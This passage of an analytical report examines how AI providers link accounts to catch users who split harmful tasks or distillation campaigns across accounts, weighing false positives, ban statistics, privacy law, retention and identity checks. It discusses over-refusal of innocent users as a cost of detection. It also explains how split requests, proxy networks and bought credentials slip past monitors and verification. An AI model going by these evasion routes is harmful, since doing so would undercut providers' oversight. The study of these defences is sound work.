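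Northcutt's team merged accounts into groups only to decide which ones to compare, and each pair still had to pass the other filters. An AI provider that banned the whole group after catching one member would be treating candidates for comparison as proven matches. Up to 89 people could lose their accounts because someone in their home had used a café's Wi-Fi.

False matches between accounts can also chain together. If 500 false links fall at random among a million accounts, nearly all of them create isolated pairs of strangers. But random network theory predicts that one enormous group will form once accounts average more than one false link each, which for a million accounts means just over one false match per million pairs. At two per million, about 80% of accounts would belong to that group. Real errors would cluster rather than fall at random, but a chain of individually plausible links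 can still connect people who have nothing in common. A provider can reduce this risk by requiring each account to match several members of a group directly.

### Who looks like one operator?

Many innocent people leave the evidence that a linkage method looks for:

| Innocent users | What their accounts have in common |
|---|---|
| A household | An address, and perhaps a device or payment card |
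| An office | An address, working hours, a billing contact and often a subject |
| A university | One address for thousands of people, with the same terms and deadlines |
| A class following one exercise | Nearly the same questions in the same week |
| Users of one VPN, a service that carries its customers' traffic through its own servers | An address they share with strangers, some of whom may be attackers |
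| Customers of one application or reseller | A server address, software and the wording it adds to requests |
| A developer with separate work and test accounts | A device, writing habits and code |
| A contractor who works in several clients' accounts | A laptop and a daily routine |

The developer's accounts have one operator, so linking them is a mistake only if the provider treats the link as misuse. The contractor is harder to classify because one person types in all the accounts, but each client controls its own account.

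Some of this resemblance comes from the providers' own rules. OpenAI allows only the person who created an account to use it, and tells anyone else to sign up separately. A family of four that follows this rule will have four accounts at one address, quite possibly on one computer.

OpenAI also limits how many paid ChatGPT accounts can use one device or payment card, according to *ChatGPT-Gerätelimits* (2026), an article by the German IT consultancy ctsd. OpenAI has not published the limits, so a family can't tell in advance whether it is near one. An Anthropic help page gives three reasons for bans: repeatedly violating its usage policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and breaking its terms of service. The page does not list having a second account as a reason in itself.

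Online courses had stricter rules. Coursera, Udacity and edX all forbade multiple accounts, so correctly linking two accounts to one learner was enough to show that the learner had broken a rule.

False links may also be more common in some groups than in others. Northcutt's filters flagged about 12% of certificates in Albania as earned through CAMEO, compared with 0.4% in the United States. Cheating may have been more common in Albania, but the filters would also flag more innocent pairs wherever more learners share an internet connection.

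### Flags per million conversations

The same calculation applies to monitors that search for related requests without linking accounts, except that it counts conversations instead of pairs. The cluster monitor that Brown and colleagues built caught 65.8% of distributed attack campaigns at a setting that interrupted 1.47% of innocent conversations. At that rate, it would interrupt 14,700 of every million innocent conversations. The table compares these interruptions with the campaigns caught. The campaign numbers in the first column are assumed, because no provider has published a real figure.

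| Assumed attack campaigns per million innocent conversations | Campaigns caught | Innocent conversations interrupted | Interruptions per campaign caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 14,700 | About 22,300 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 14,700 | About 2,230 |
| 100 | 66 | 14,700 | About 223 |
| 1,000 | 658 | 14,700 | About 22 |

The bottom row is closest to the test itself, which had one attack conversation for every hundred innocent ones. The higher rows also depend on the assumption that the monitor would keep the same two rates if attacks were much rarer. That is probably optimistic, because its advantage over a standard monitor narrowed as innocent traffic grew.

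A more sensitive setting caught 85.0% of campaigns and interrupted 4.30% of innocent conversations. With 100 campaigns per million conversations, it would catch about 19 more campaigns and interrupt another 28,300 innocent conversations, or nearly 1,500 for each extra campaign caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the campaigns would have done.

Some users would be interrupted much more often than others. If mistakes were independent, a user who had 100 conversations would have a 77% chance of being interrupted at least once. In practice, a security engineer would probably be interrupted many times and a person asking for recipes almost never. A provider that suspended accounts after a single flag would therefore lose many of its heaviest legitimate users.

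### What the ban figures show

Providers do flag innocent users, but their published figures give little indication of how often. The most useful figures come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and its predecessors, *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). A further edition covers the second half of 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
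|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose nearly eightfold and reversals about twenty-five-fold. Anthropic does not explain either increase. It may have begun to ban on weaker evidence, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes.

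The 42,000 reversals in early 2026 equal 0.37% of that period's bans, but this is not an error rate, because only about one ban in thirty led to an appeal. Some innocent people will have given up or opened an account elsewhere, while someone who registered thousands of accounts automatically has little reason to appeal each ban. If the 10.6% reversal rate among appeals applied to all bans, about 1.2 million would have been wrongful. That is probably much too high, because people who believe they are innocent are more likely to appeal. The true number could lie almost anywhere between 42,000 and 1.2 million, and a rejected appeal doesn't prove that the ban was right.

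These figures also cannot be used to calculate a false-positive rate per innocent account, because they do not include the number of innocent accounts that Anthropic checked. The company does not report how many bans were based on a link to another account, or how many of those bans it reversed.

OpenAI's figures don't measure how many innocent users would be flagged. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the accompanying data cover users in the European Union and services such as ChatGPT, but it does not list the API. The data also count a warning as a suspension, and one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions, so the total is not the number of people banned.

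### Wrongful bans on record

OpenAI has admitted to some wrongful bans. Pingoru, which copies companies' service notices, lists a problem with account access on 5 June 2026 that lasted nearly 17 hours (*Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts*, 2026). A user called rvarella received a ban email that day and posted on OpenAI's forum, afraid of losing years of work (*Account Deactivated*). OpenAI's support staff later confirmed in reply that an error had deactivated some accounts. They then reported that a review had upheld rvarella's ban, and declined to give any further reason. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI banned rvarella by mistake or with good grounds, which is a problem for anyone trying to appeal.

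After another wave of deactivations later that month, a user in the forum thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives* quoted an email in which OpenAI apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account. OpenAI has not said that either wave resulted from mistakenly attributing different users' accounts to the same operator.

A wave of bans in November 2026 may have involved such mistakes. Sina's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes ChatGPT users who lost access without warning, including subscribers paying $200 a month. Accounts registered in bulk and accounts that shared a payment card or device were among the worst affected. Some users said they had followed the rules but were banned for a supposed connection to accounts OpenAI had already banned. These are the users' own claims, and OpenAI's public reply gave no reason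 for the bans. The complaints are worth investigating, but they don't establish that the links were false.

The best-documented recent mistake, which was unrelated to AI misuse, happened in November 2026, when Google disabled the account of a developer named Noah while he was trying to complete an identity check for its coding app, Antigravity. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google blamed its systems for detecting hijacked accounts and restored the account within a day. By then, millions of people had seen Noah's complaint and a Google DeepMind employee had promised to help, whereas most users have only the appeal form.

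### A certificate or a livelihood

A learner whom the CAMEO filters wrongly flagged might have had to defend a certificate after the course ended. For most of them this was hypothetical, because Northcutt's team wanted to estimate how common cheating was and could do so without accusing anybody. The team could also collect a whole course's evidence first, and a cheat they missed would receive an undeserved certificate.

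An AI provider has less time, and both wrongful bans and missed attacks can do much more harm. A wrongful ban can stop a programmer halfway through a job or close a business whose product runs on the model. Sina mentions reports that Anthropic cut off a company with three million users overnight, and in another case banned more than sixty paid accounts at once. A missed attack could mean a break-in at a hospital or help with a biological weapon.

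A simple rule shows why one threshold can't suit both settings. Let p be the probability that a flagged user is guilty, c the harm a response does to an innocent user, and m the harm it prevents if the user is guilty. The response does more good than harm when:

p > c / (c + m)

The right threshold for acting depends on the response as well as on the offence. Suppose a false accusation of cheating does four times as much harm as an undeserved certificate. The course team should then accuse only if it is more than 80% sure. Now suppose that stopping an attack on an AI service prevents 1,000 units of harm, while a short delay does an innocent user 1 unit of harm and losing the account does 500. A delay is justified if the probability that the user is an attacker is above about 0.1%, but suspension only if it is above 33%. These numbers are invented, and a delay may prevent much less harm than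 assumed here because it may not stop the attack.

The 80% threshold would be too high for an AI provider deciding whether to have someone review a suspected attack, because the attacker might already have the answers by the time the provider was that sure. The 0.1% threshold would be absurdly low for accusing learners.

The probability in the formula must also be the probability of misuse, not of common ownership. In the earlier example, 84% of the links were correct. If only one in ten operators with several accounts were splitting a harmful task, the probability of misuse would be about 8%. That is high enough to justify a delay in this example, but much too low to justify suspension.

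### What each response needs

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company can warn users, limit their access or end it, and that it considers how severe a violation is and whether there were earlier ones. A provider that suspects several accounts of working together could likewise match its response to the strength of its evidence.

Human review can start from weak evidence, such as two accounts with similar timetables and questions that might fit together, because it doesn't have to interrupt anyone's work. The main limit is the number of reviewers. If a million innocent conversations produced 14,700 flags, a reviewer who could assess 100 a day would need 147 working days to review them all. This would also mean reading many innocent people's conversations.

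Slowing the service makes sense when there is good evidence that accounts are working together to send a large volume of requests, as in distillation. It would barely inconvenience the hobbyist, who needs three answers, but it could ruin an application whose customers expect an immediate reply. A provider should therefore check whether the accounts belong to a shared application before slowing them.

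A provider should have stronger evidence that accounts are linked before it asks for verification, preferably two signals with different causes, such as a shared device and an unusual passage that moved from one account to the other. Google plans to let more users recover suspended accounts by text message, which is easy for anyone who still has the right phone.

Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reports complaints from people who lost access to Claude after proving their identity with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the cause. If it was, the check gave the company a new reason to exclude these users instead of clearing them of suspicion.

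Before suspending an account, a provider should have strong evidence both that the account shares an operator with the others and that it took part in something harmful. A link to a banned account can only be evidence of the shared operator. When serious harm seems imminent, a provider may reasonably suspend first and investigate afterwards, but it should then give the user a quick review by a person who can see the evidence and reverse the decision.

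The provider can also limit the damage if it is wrong. Google's stated policy is to warn people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity and then disable only that service, leaving their email and photos alone. Anthropic lets individual subscribers log in to export their data after banning them for breaking its usage policy. An innocent programmer would still lose the tool, but could take the work elsewhere while waiting for an answer.

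## What does linking accounts cost in privacy?

A provider has to examine everyone's accounts to find the few operators who split a harmful task. In the earlier example of a million accounts, 1,000 operators had three accounts each and everyone else had one. The provider would also have to compare the records of those other 997,000 people to find the operators.

### What a provider has to know

Providers already collect most of the data needed to link accounts. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists names, payment details, IP addresses, device identifiers, times of access and everything users type or upload. OpenAI also receives information from security partners. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* includes "probabilistic identifiers", which usually means a guess that two visits came from the same device because its settings match. Anthropic has used identity, payment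 and technical data, together with conversations, to investigate fraud and crime.

To link accounts, the provider has to keep their data in a searchable form and compare each account with many others, including ones it banned long ago. Each signal also reveals more than who the operator is. IP addresses show when someone is at home, at the office or abroad, and a year of login times shows when they sleep.

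The text of conversations reveals the most about users. A clickstream from an online course may show that a learner struggled with a physics problem. But people ask an AI system what a biopsy result means or whether to plead guilty, and they paste in unpublished research or an employer's source code. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), compared such conversations to talking to a doctor or a lawyer in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, and expected AI accounts to be among "the most personally sensitive accounts you'll ever have".

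### Accounts that are safer apart

Suppose a physics teacher uses her school account to plan lessons and a private account, under a nickname, to ask about living with a rare illness. Her name appears only in the school account and her illness only in the private one, so someone would have to link the two to learn that she is ill.

Linking two accounts can identify a person even if neither account contains a name. Suppose one shows that its user teaches physics and the other that its user has a particular illness. A city of a million people might have 500 physics teachers and 1,000 people with the illness. If the two are unrelated, the expected number of people in both groups is only 0.5 (500 × 1,000 / 1,000,000), so the linked record probably fits just one person.

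The school might learn about the teacher's private account without anyone intending it. OpenAI lets the administrators of a business account see its members' content, and it may tell an employer that someone has opened an account with a work email address. If a provider suspended the teacher's school account because of something in her private account, an explanation of the suspension could reveal that the private account exists and what she used it for. A provider that links accounts therefore needs a rule about what it tells each account's owner.

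For a journalist, a correct link can be more dangerous than a false one. She might use a pseudonymous account to translate leaked government documents and an ordinary account, paid for with her own card, to plan a holiday. If she uses both from home, the provider could connect the documents to her name. OpenAI's European policy lets it disclose personal data to authorities when the law requires it, and also when it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. A dissident linked this way could go to prison. If the provider wrongly linked the pseudonymous account to the journalist's flatmate, the police could go after the flatmate instead.

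### How long the record lasts

Consumer chats usually stay on the service until the user deletes them. According to *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, but can keep anything its safety systems have flagged for much longer. Standard retention periods for business customers are shorter, as described in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Google's *Abuse monitoring* and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which covers Amazon's service for using other companies' models.

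| Service | Ordinary conversations | What safety rules can change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Europe | Until deletion, then up to 30 days | Longer after a ban, with no fixed limit |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if OpenAI needs them to prevent harm |
| Claude consumer plans | Until deletion, then up to 30 days | Flagged text for up to 2 years, its safety scores for up to 7 |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Same as for consumers |
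| Gemini API | 55 days | Staff may read flagged text |
| Google Cloud, most models | No abuse log unless flagged | Suspicious prompts for up to 90 days |
| OpenAI's commercial models on Bedrock | No abuse log unless flagged | Flagged text for up to 30 days |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock | Up to 30 days | Amazon's staff may read flagged text |

Anthropic's own documents differ on the storage of API conversations. *API and data retention* states that the company stores none by default, except for its most capable models. Both documents allow it to keep flagged conversations for two years, even when a customer's contract otherwise forbids storage. A mistaken flag can therefore leave an innocent person's conversation exposed for much longer than if it had not been flagged.

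A log of flagged prompts would not include the robot hobbyist's questions, because each one looks harmless. To uncover the robot project later, a provider has to keep everyone else's harmless requests too.

### When a contract forbids storage

Businesses such as banks and hospitals can negotiate contracts that forbid storage of their data, an arrangement called zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the existing safety checks for these customers assess each interaction separately, so the battery question is no longer available when the motor question is checked. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

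Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for its most capable models took effect in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation for a reason such as a safety flag, and each access is recorded in a log that they cannot alter.

OpenAI chose a different compromise, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August. Its Private Safety Processing looks for patterns across interactions but shows OpenAI's staff only the type and severity of a suspected problem. According to the consultancy Convective's article *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, the system encrypts an interaction if a classifier flags it or a sampling rule selects it, then stores the record in the customer's own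 cloud storage for 30 days while OpenAI keeps an index.

This protects the customer well but could miss most of a split task. If no classifier refers any of the hobbyist's three questions and the rule samples 10% of interactions at random, the chance that the system keeps all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

Anthropic's scheme for customer-held storage, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, analyses a rolling window of traffic, so it should retain more of the pieces of a split task. Anthropic sends alerts straight to the customer, whose staff investigate them. This works well if a thief has stolen the customer's key, but badly if the customer is the attacker, like the shell company that Anthropic connected to MiniMax. However, only eligible businesses can use the scheme.

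Neither company says in its announcement whether its system can compare two customers' records. Amazon itself stores the Bedrock conversations it retains and does not share them with the models' developers. If the hobbyist asked one question through Bedrock and another through Anthropic's own API, neither company would have both questions.

OpenAI's API terms also include a narrower option. OpenAI can withdraw a customer's zero retention for particular models by written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store and read that customer's flagged conversations. This doesn't affect other customers, but OpenAI must first have some reason to suspect that customer.

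Individuals have less choice. OpenAI's scheme does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. A bank can therefore use it to keep prompts from OpenAI's staff, but a freelance journalist with a personal subscription cannot.

### What European law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, protects a pseudonymous user if someone could reasonably work out who that user is. A company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. For detecting misuse, Anthropic has relied on "legitimate interests", which does not require consent. This basis applies only if the company has a lawful purpose, the processing is necessary for that purpose, and the user's interests do not outweigh it.

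The first condition is easy to meet, because the GDPR mentions fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. Necessity is harder to show. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a social network has an interest in its security, but left a German court to check whether Meta needed data from outside the network to protect it. A provider that links accounts would face a similar question about whether it needs each signal.

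Data minimisation also limits a company to the data it needs for its purpose. If a shared payment card is enough to connect two suspicious accounts, the provider will struggle to justify comparing the writing of all its users. Data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation has extra protection. A company needs an additional exception to process it, and legitimate interests does not qualify. This creates a problem for any system that scans millions of conversations, because people mention their illnesses in them.

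The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can be such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a score for how likely two accounts are to share an operator might count if reviewers almost always ban accounts with high scores.

In the older version of its policy, Anthropic says it does not make automated decisions of this kind. It banned an average of about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, far too many for people to examine carefully without a very large staff. If Anthropic's position hasn't changed, it must either have that staff or consider most bans too minor for the rule to apply. A ban would probably be serious for someone whose business depends on the account.

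Under the ePrivacy Directive, a separate EU law, a website needs consent to read information on a user's device unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. The rule applies to device fingerprinting, in which a website recognises a browser by details such as its settings and screen size. Consent is a poor basis for catching attackers, because they can refuse it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an exception for keeping a service secure. This would make it easier to justify matching attackers' devices, and also the teacher's.

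The United States has no general federal privacy law, but Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's face. People can sue for $1,000 if a company breaks the rule negligently, or $5,000 if recklessly or on purpose. The law matters here because Anthropic may ask flagged users to prove their identity. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that an outside company, Persona, processes their documents and biometric data. An earlier security incident exposed about 2,500 Persona files, though it is unclear how sensitive they were.

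The Illinois law strictly regulates the scan that might clear a user of suspicion, and gives the user strong rights over it. The law does not cover login times, payment cards or ordinary prompts, so it gives the user no rights over the comparison that made them a suspect.

### Ways to look at less

Deleting data sooner is the simplest protection, because nobody can steal or demand a record that no longer exists. But records kept for only 30 days never cover all of a two-month project.

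A provider can also store hashes of identifiers. The same input always gives the same hash, so the provider can see that two accounts used one payment card without storing the card number. An ordinary hash protects an IP address poorly, because the older and still common type of address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and a computer can hash them all and look for the match. Adding a secret key prevents this unless someone obtains the key. Changing the key every month limits the damage if that happens, but it also stops the provider from linking accounts across months.

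A provider that stores vectors instead of text can search for related requests without keeping anyone's exact words, but those words can sometimes be reconstructed from the vectors. In 2023, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues reconstructed 92% of short passages exactly from their vectors alone. A provider should therefore guard a database of vectors almost as carefully as the conversations themselves.

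Anthropic uses Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in 2024, to study groups instead of individuals. A model summarises each conversation without identifying details. Clio groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Clio then discards groups with too few users, and another check removes descriptions that still contain private information. Anthropic has since used Clio for public reports on how people use Claude at work.

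Clio can reveal coordination that no single conversation shows. It helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts writing spam for search engines, although none of their conversations broke the rules individually. To ban the network, Anthropic had to trace the group back to its accounts. The minimum group size, which protects a person with an unusual problem, would also hide the hobbyist's three accounts. The protection works only if different accounts belong to different people, so an operator with enough accounts could bring a group up to the minimum size even if it included only one other person.

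Google researchers went further in 2025 with Urania, a system that uses differential privacy. This technique adds random noise so that one user's data can change the results only slightly. In its simplest form, it limits any alarm based only on those results:

chance of an alarm with the attack ≤ e^(kε) × chance of an alarm without it

Here k is the number of accounts in the attack, and ε is a privacy setting that is stricter when smaller. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the provider accepts a false alarm in 1% of cases. An attack from three accounts would then set off the alarm at most 1.35% of the time, so the alarm would be almost useless against it. With a thousand accounts, the formula puts no practical limit on detection. Strong aggregate privacy therefore rules out reliable detection of a small split task, but not of a large distillation campaign.

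Another approach keeps identities hidden until there is enough evidence. Apple announced such a system in 2021 to find known images of child abuse in people's photo collections. Each match would have supplied part of a digital key, and Apple could have opened the matching images only after about 30 matches. This protects people from one or two false matches. But it depends on counting matches, and the hobbyist's harmless questions would not match anything.

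Providers can also run the analysis inside protected hardware that staff cannot look into, and let outsiders verify which program is running. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that these guarantees are stronger than a written policy, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. An appeal is hard to decide if the reviewer can't see the conversation that led to the ban.

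### Preventing harm without watching everyone

The case for linking accounts is strongest where the harm would be catastrophic. If a provider cannot tell who is collecting the answers, its main alternative is to refuse more requests from people who have done nothing wrong. A researcher who needs an answer might prefer having her payment card checked to being refused.

Critics worry that once a provider can link accounts and infer people's aims, it could search for almost anything by changing the list of forbidden aims. In 2022, Apple abandoned its plan to scan iCloud photos for child abuse images after opponents warned that governments could make it look for political material. Courts can also override a provider's promises to delete data. In May 2025, a US judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted.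 The order lasted until September and affected millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different ways of linking accounts. Comparing the payment cards and devices of accounts that have already asked for dangerous capabilities exposes far fewer people than searching everyone's records. Comparing everyone's writing exposes all users, including teachers and journalists. No provider has demonstrated that this helps, since none has published how many split tasks it caught that way.

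A narrow search would miss attacks made entirely of ordinary questions like the hobbyist's. Providers should accept that unless they can show that a wider search prevents severe harm. Someone outside the company should be able to check the results and any later change in what the system looks for.

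## Can providers make extra accounts costly or links more reliable?

A provider that knows more about who opens an account has less to infer from behaviour. Because requests alone can't show who combines the answers, Sun and colleagues suggest using other evidence, such as payments, reputation and credentials that protect privacy. They also suggest restricting what people can do with a model, for example by limiting its tools, but note that such measures make access harder.

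### One verified account per person

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes two checks that the company may require before a customer can use certain models or features. A business supplies its registration details and official documents. An individual photographs a government-issued identity document and may also have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation.

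This rule was looser in April 2025, when Singh reported in the Indian newspaper Business Standard that one document could verify a new organisation every 90 days. At that rate, an operator could have verified four or five in a year. Now the operator needs another person's document for every extra verified account.

However, the limit applies only to access that requires verification. OpenAI lets people who fail verification keep the access they already have, so the robot hobbyist could still use three unverified accounts if an ordinary model can answer the questions.

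Anthropic began asking for documents more recently. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported the company's preparations in June. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may be asked for ID when they try to use certain capabilities or during a routine check. Anthropic does not explain on that page whether one person can verify several accounts. If it checked each account separately, the hobbyist would pass three times.

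Neither company accepts photocopies or digital identity cards, and many people have no official document at all. The World Bank put their number at about 850 million in 2023. Even a valid document may not be enough. *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on the company's forum, describes a user being refused access after passing the ID check, with no reason given and no second attempt. This is one user's account, but under OpenAI's rules, staff cannot override a result or give details of a decision. Anthropic lets people who have used up their attempts contact its staff.

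No provider has published figures on how much these checks reduce misuse. In February 2026, Anthropic reported tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. In September it was still reporting campaigns with thousands of accounts. The campaigns might have been larger without the new checks, but operators evidently had other ways to get accounts. A check on businesses may do little to stop an operator with a properly registered company, such as the shell company that Anthropic connected to MiniMax.

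### Paying and waiting

Google requires payment for access to some of its models. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* that the company had opened Gemini 4 Carbon to paying developers and businesses.

Google's *Billing* sets out spending limits for the Gemini API. New accounts start on a free tier, and linking a billing account lets the customer spend up to $250. The cap rises to $2,000 once the customer has paid $100 and three days have passed since the first payment. It rises to at least $20,000 once the customer has paid $1,000 and 30 days have passed since the first payment.

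An operator who wanted $1 million of usage at once would need 4,000 accounts at the lowest paid cap, but only 500 at the next. The $100 is not really a cost, because it buys usage the operator wanted anyway. The wait and the need for enough payment methods are bigger obstacles, and using one card for many accounts gives the provider a way to link them.

The hobbyist's three questions would cost almost nothing, and the free tier might cover them. Payment limits therefore do little against a small split task, but they can hurt innocent customers, such as a start-up whose application suddenly becomes popular. According to a reply in the forum thread *Gemini API blocked because AI Studio identity verification is pending (Hackathon Deadline)*, Google also withholds prepaid credit while it checks the identity behind a billing account.

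### Proving that you are one person

An identity check tells the provider who someone is, but the provider may only need to know that the person doesn't already have too many accounts. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an issuer, such as a government office, check that someone is a real person who has not already received a credential from it. The person could then prove this to websites without giving a name.

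In their proposal, a person has a different pseudonym on each website and keeps it whenever they return. The websites can't match these pseudonyms, even if they cooperate with the issuer. An AI provider could therefore allow one account per person without learning who anyone is.

Some people have good reasons for two accounts, like the teacher who asked about her illness under a nickname. Cryptographers have a method for allowing several while keeping them separate. Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues described a version in *How to win the clonewars* (2006). The issuer certifies a secret number, s, which stays on the person's phone. When the person opens an account, the phone calculates a tag:

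tag = F(s, service, i), where i is a whole number from 1 to N

F is a function that produces a random-looking string, "service" is the provider's name, and N is the number of accounts each person may have. The phone also sends the provider a zero-knowledge proof that the tag comes from a certified secret and that i is within the limit, without revealing s or i.

Suppose N is 2. The hobbyist opens one account with i = 1 and another with i = 2. The tags look unrelated, so the provider can't tell that the accounts belong to the same person. To open a third, the hobbyist would have to use 1 or 2 again. That would produce a tag the provider already has, so the provider would refuse the account.

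The hobbyist now has to ask at least two of the three questions from the same account, where a monitor can read them together. But the provider still doesn't know who the hobbyist is or which other account is theirs, so if it bans one account, the other stays open. The credential also doesn't stop three members of a robotics club from each using their own and sharing the answers.

A provider could use the same method to limit attempts instead of accounts by putting the type of request and the month into the tag. This could address repeated attempts, which steeply raised attack success in the calculations by Sun and colleagues. With a limit of one attempt, a lone attacker could not retry a refused piece, however many accounts they had. Innocent people would also lose their second attempts, and the provider would have to recognise reworded requests for the same thing.

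The table compares what an operator would need for three accounts, like the hobbyist's, and for 5,000, about the size of one of Alibaba's pools.

| Rule | For 3 accounts | For 5,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| One verified account per person | 2 other people | 4,999 other people |
| $100 of payments per account before a higher limit | $300 of usage | $500,000 of usage |
| A credential that allows two accounts per person | 1 other person | 2,499 other people |

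All three rules make a large distillation campaign much harder to run. They barely affect someone with two willing friends.

Operators can also buy or steal credentials. World, a company that Altman co-founded, scans people's irises and gives them a digital ID, which could help those without documents. In 2023, news outlets reported that buyers in China were obtaining IDs registered by people in poorer countries. Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials expire so that stolen ones are less valuable, but an owner who sold a credential could renew it for the buyer. An operator could also get credentials from several issuers. Someone with a credential from each of five issuers could have five times as many accounts.

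Iris scans also raise privacy concerns, and Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting them in 2024. Adler and colleagues' paper is a proposal, so it offers no evidence of how well such credentials would work against people who run many AI accounts.

### Who gets the sensitive answers

In the online courses, withholding answers or giving each account problems with different numbers seemed to work better against copying than catching the people who did it. An AI provider can't assign each user a different task, but it can restrict sensitive answers to approved people, or provide them only through tools that limit their use.

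The largest AI companies already do this for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware and checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attempts to break into systems | Organisations | 75 |
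| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

Applicants prove their identity or register their business with Anthropic, and describe their work. Higher levels require more evidence, such as security certifications or a test report. Anthropic and the US government review applications for the highest level together.

Approving users can let a provider refuse fewer innocent people. When Sun and colleagues assumed that innocent and attacking accounts looked alike, stopping every attack meant blocking 17.54% of matched controls. If approved users made nine in ten of the innocent requests for the blocked pieces, the provider could answer those requests and wrongly refuse only about 1.75% of controls. An attacker without an approved account would still fail, however many times they tried.

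The programme also makes an account's history more informative. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data, and approval initially covers only work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to serve clients needs separate approval, under which the firm's staff write the prompts and clients receive only finished work. This makes an account less likely to mix requests from many unrelated customers, as a reseller's does. Anthropic also requires customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft to link those cloud accounts to their application. This helps close a gap that distillers had exploited by using proxy networks to spread traffic across Anthropic's own API and other companies' clouds.

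An approved account is more useful to a thief, so the programmes require better security. Anthropic's lowest level requires API keys to expire within seven days, and will ban them from 15 December 2026. In the ShinyHunters case, a seven-day limit would have cut the thieves' access from three weeks to at most one, unless they could also steal the replacement key.

These programmes restrict only requests that the provider considers sensitive. Anyone can still use Claude to review code or fix known flaws without joining, so an attacker who can split a task entirely into such everyday requests doesn't need approval.

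It also matters whether the provider limits what a model can do or only makes it refuse some requests. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. In one example, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a program demonstrating a published flaw, but wrote it for a verified defender. GPT-5.5-Cyber could also test the flaw on a live system. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, not to be much more capable. Someone who split up the work could therefore try to get the same expertise piece by piece from the ordinary model.

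Google restricts access to the model itself. Under Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, only selected partners can use its Gemini models for cybersecurity, so outsiders can't extract pieces of a harmful task from them. The company checks each organisation's security history and record of ethical work, and partners must track which employees use the model and may not resell access. Partners can also use it through CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs flaws. According to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, the agent produces tested repairs inside the customer's own cloud environment. A tool like this can help defenders without answering every question an attacker might ask.

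Providers face a similar choice in biology. In 2025, OpenAI announced access to a less restricted version of GPT-5 for vetted institutions working on biodefence and other life sciences. An employer can confirm that a scientist has a legitimate reason to study a virus, but not what the scientist will do with the model's answers. The FBI concluded that an army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Checks on location can also exclude researchers whose work is harmless, as it was for most of those in Anthropic's review of adversarial state institutions.

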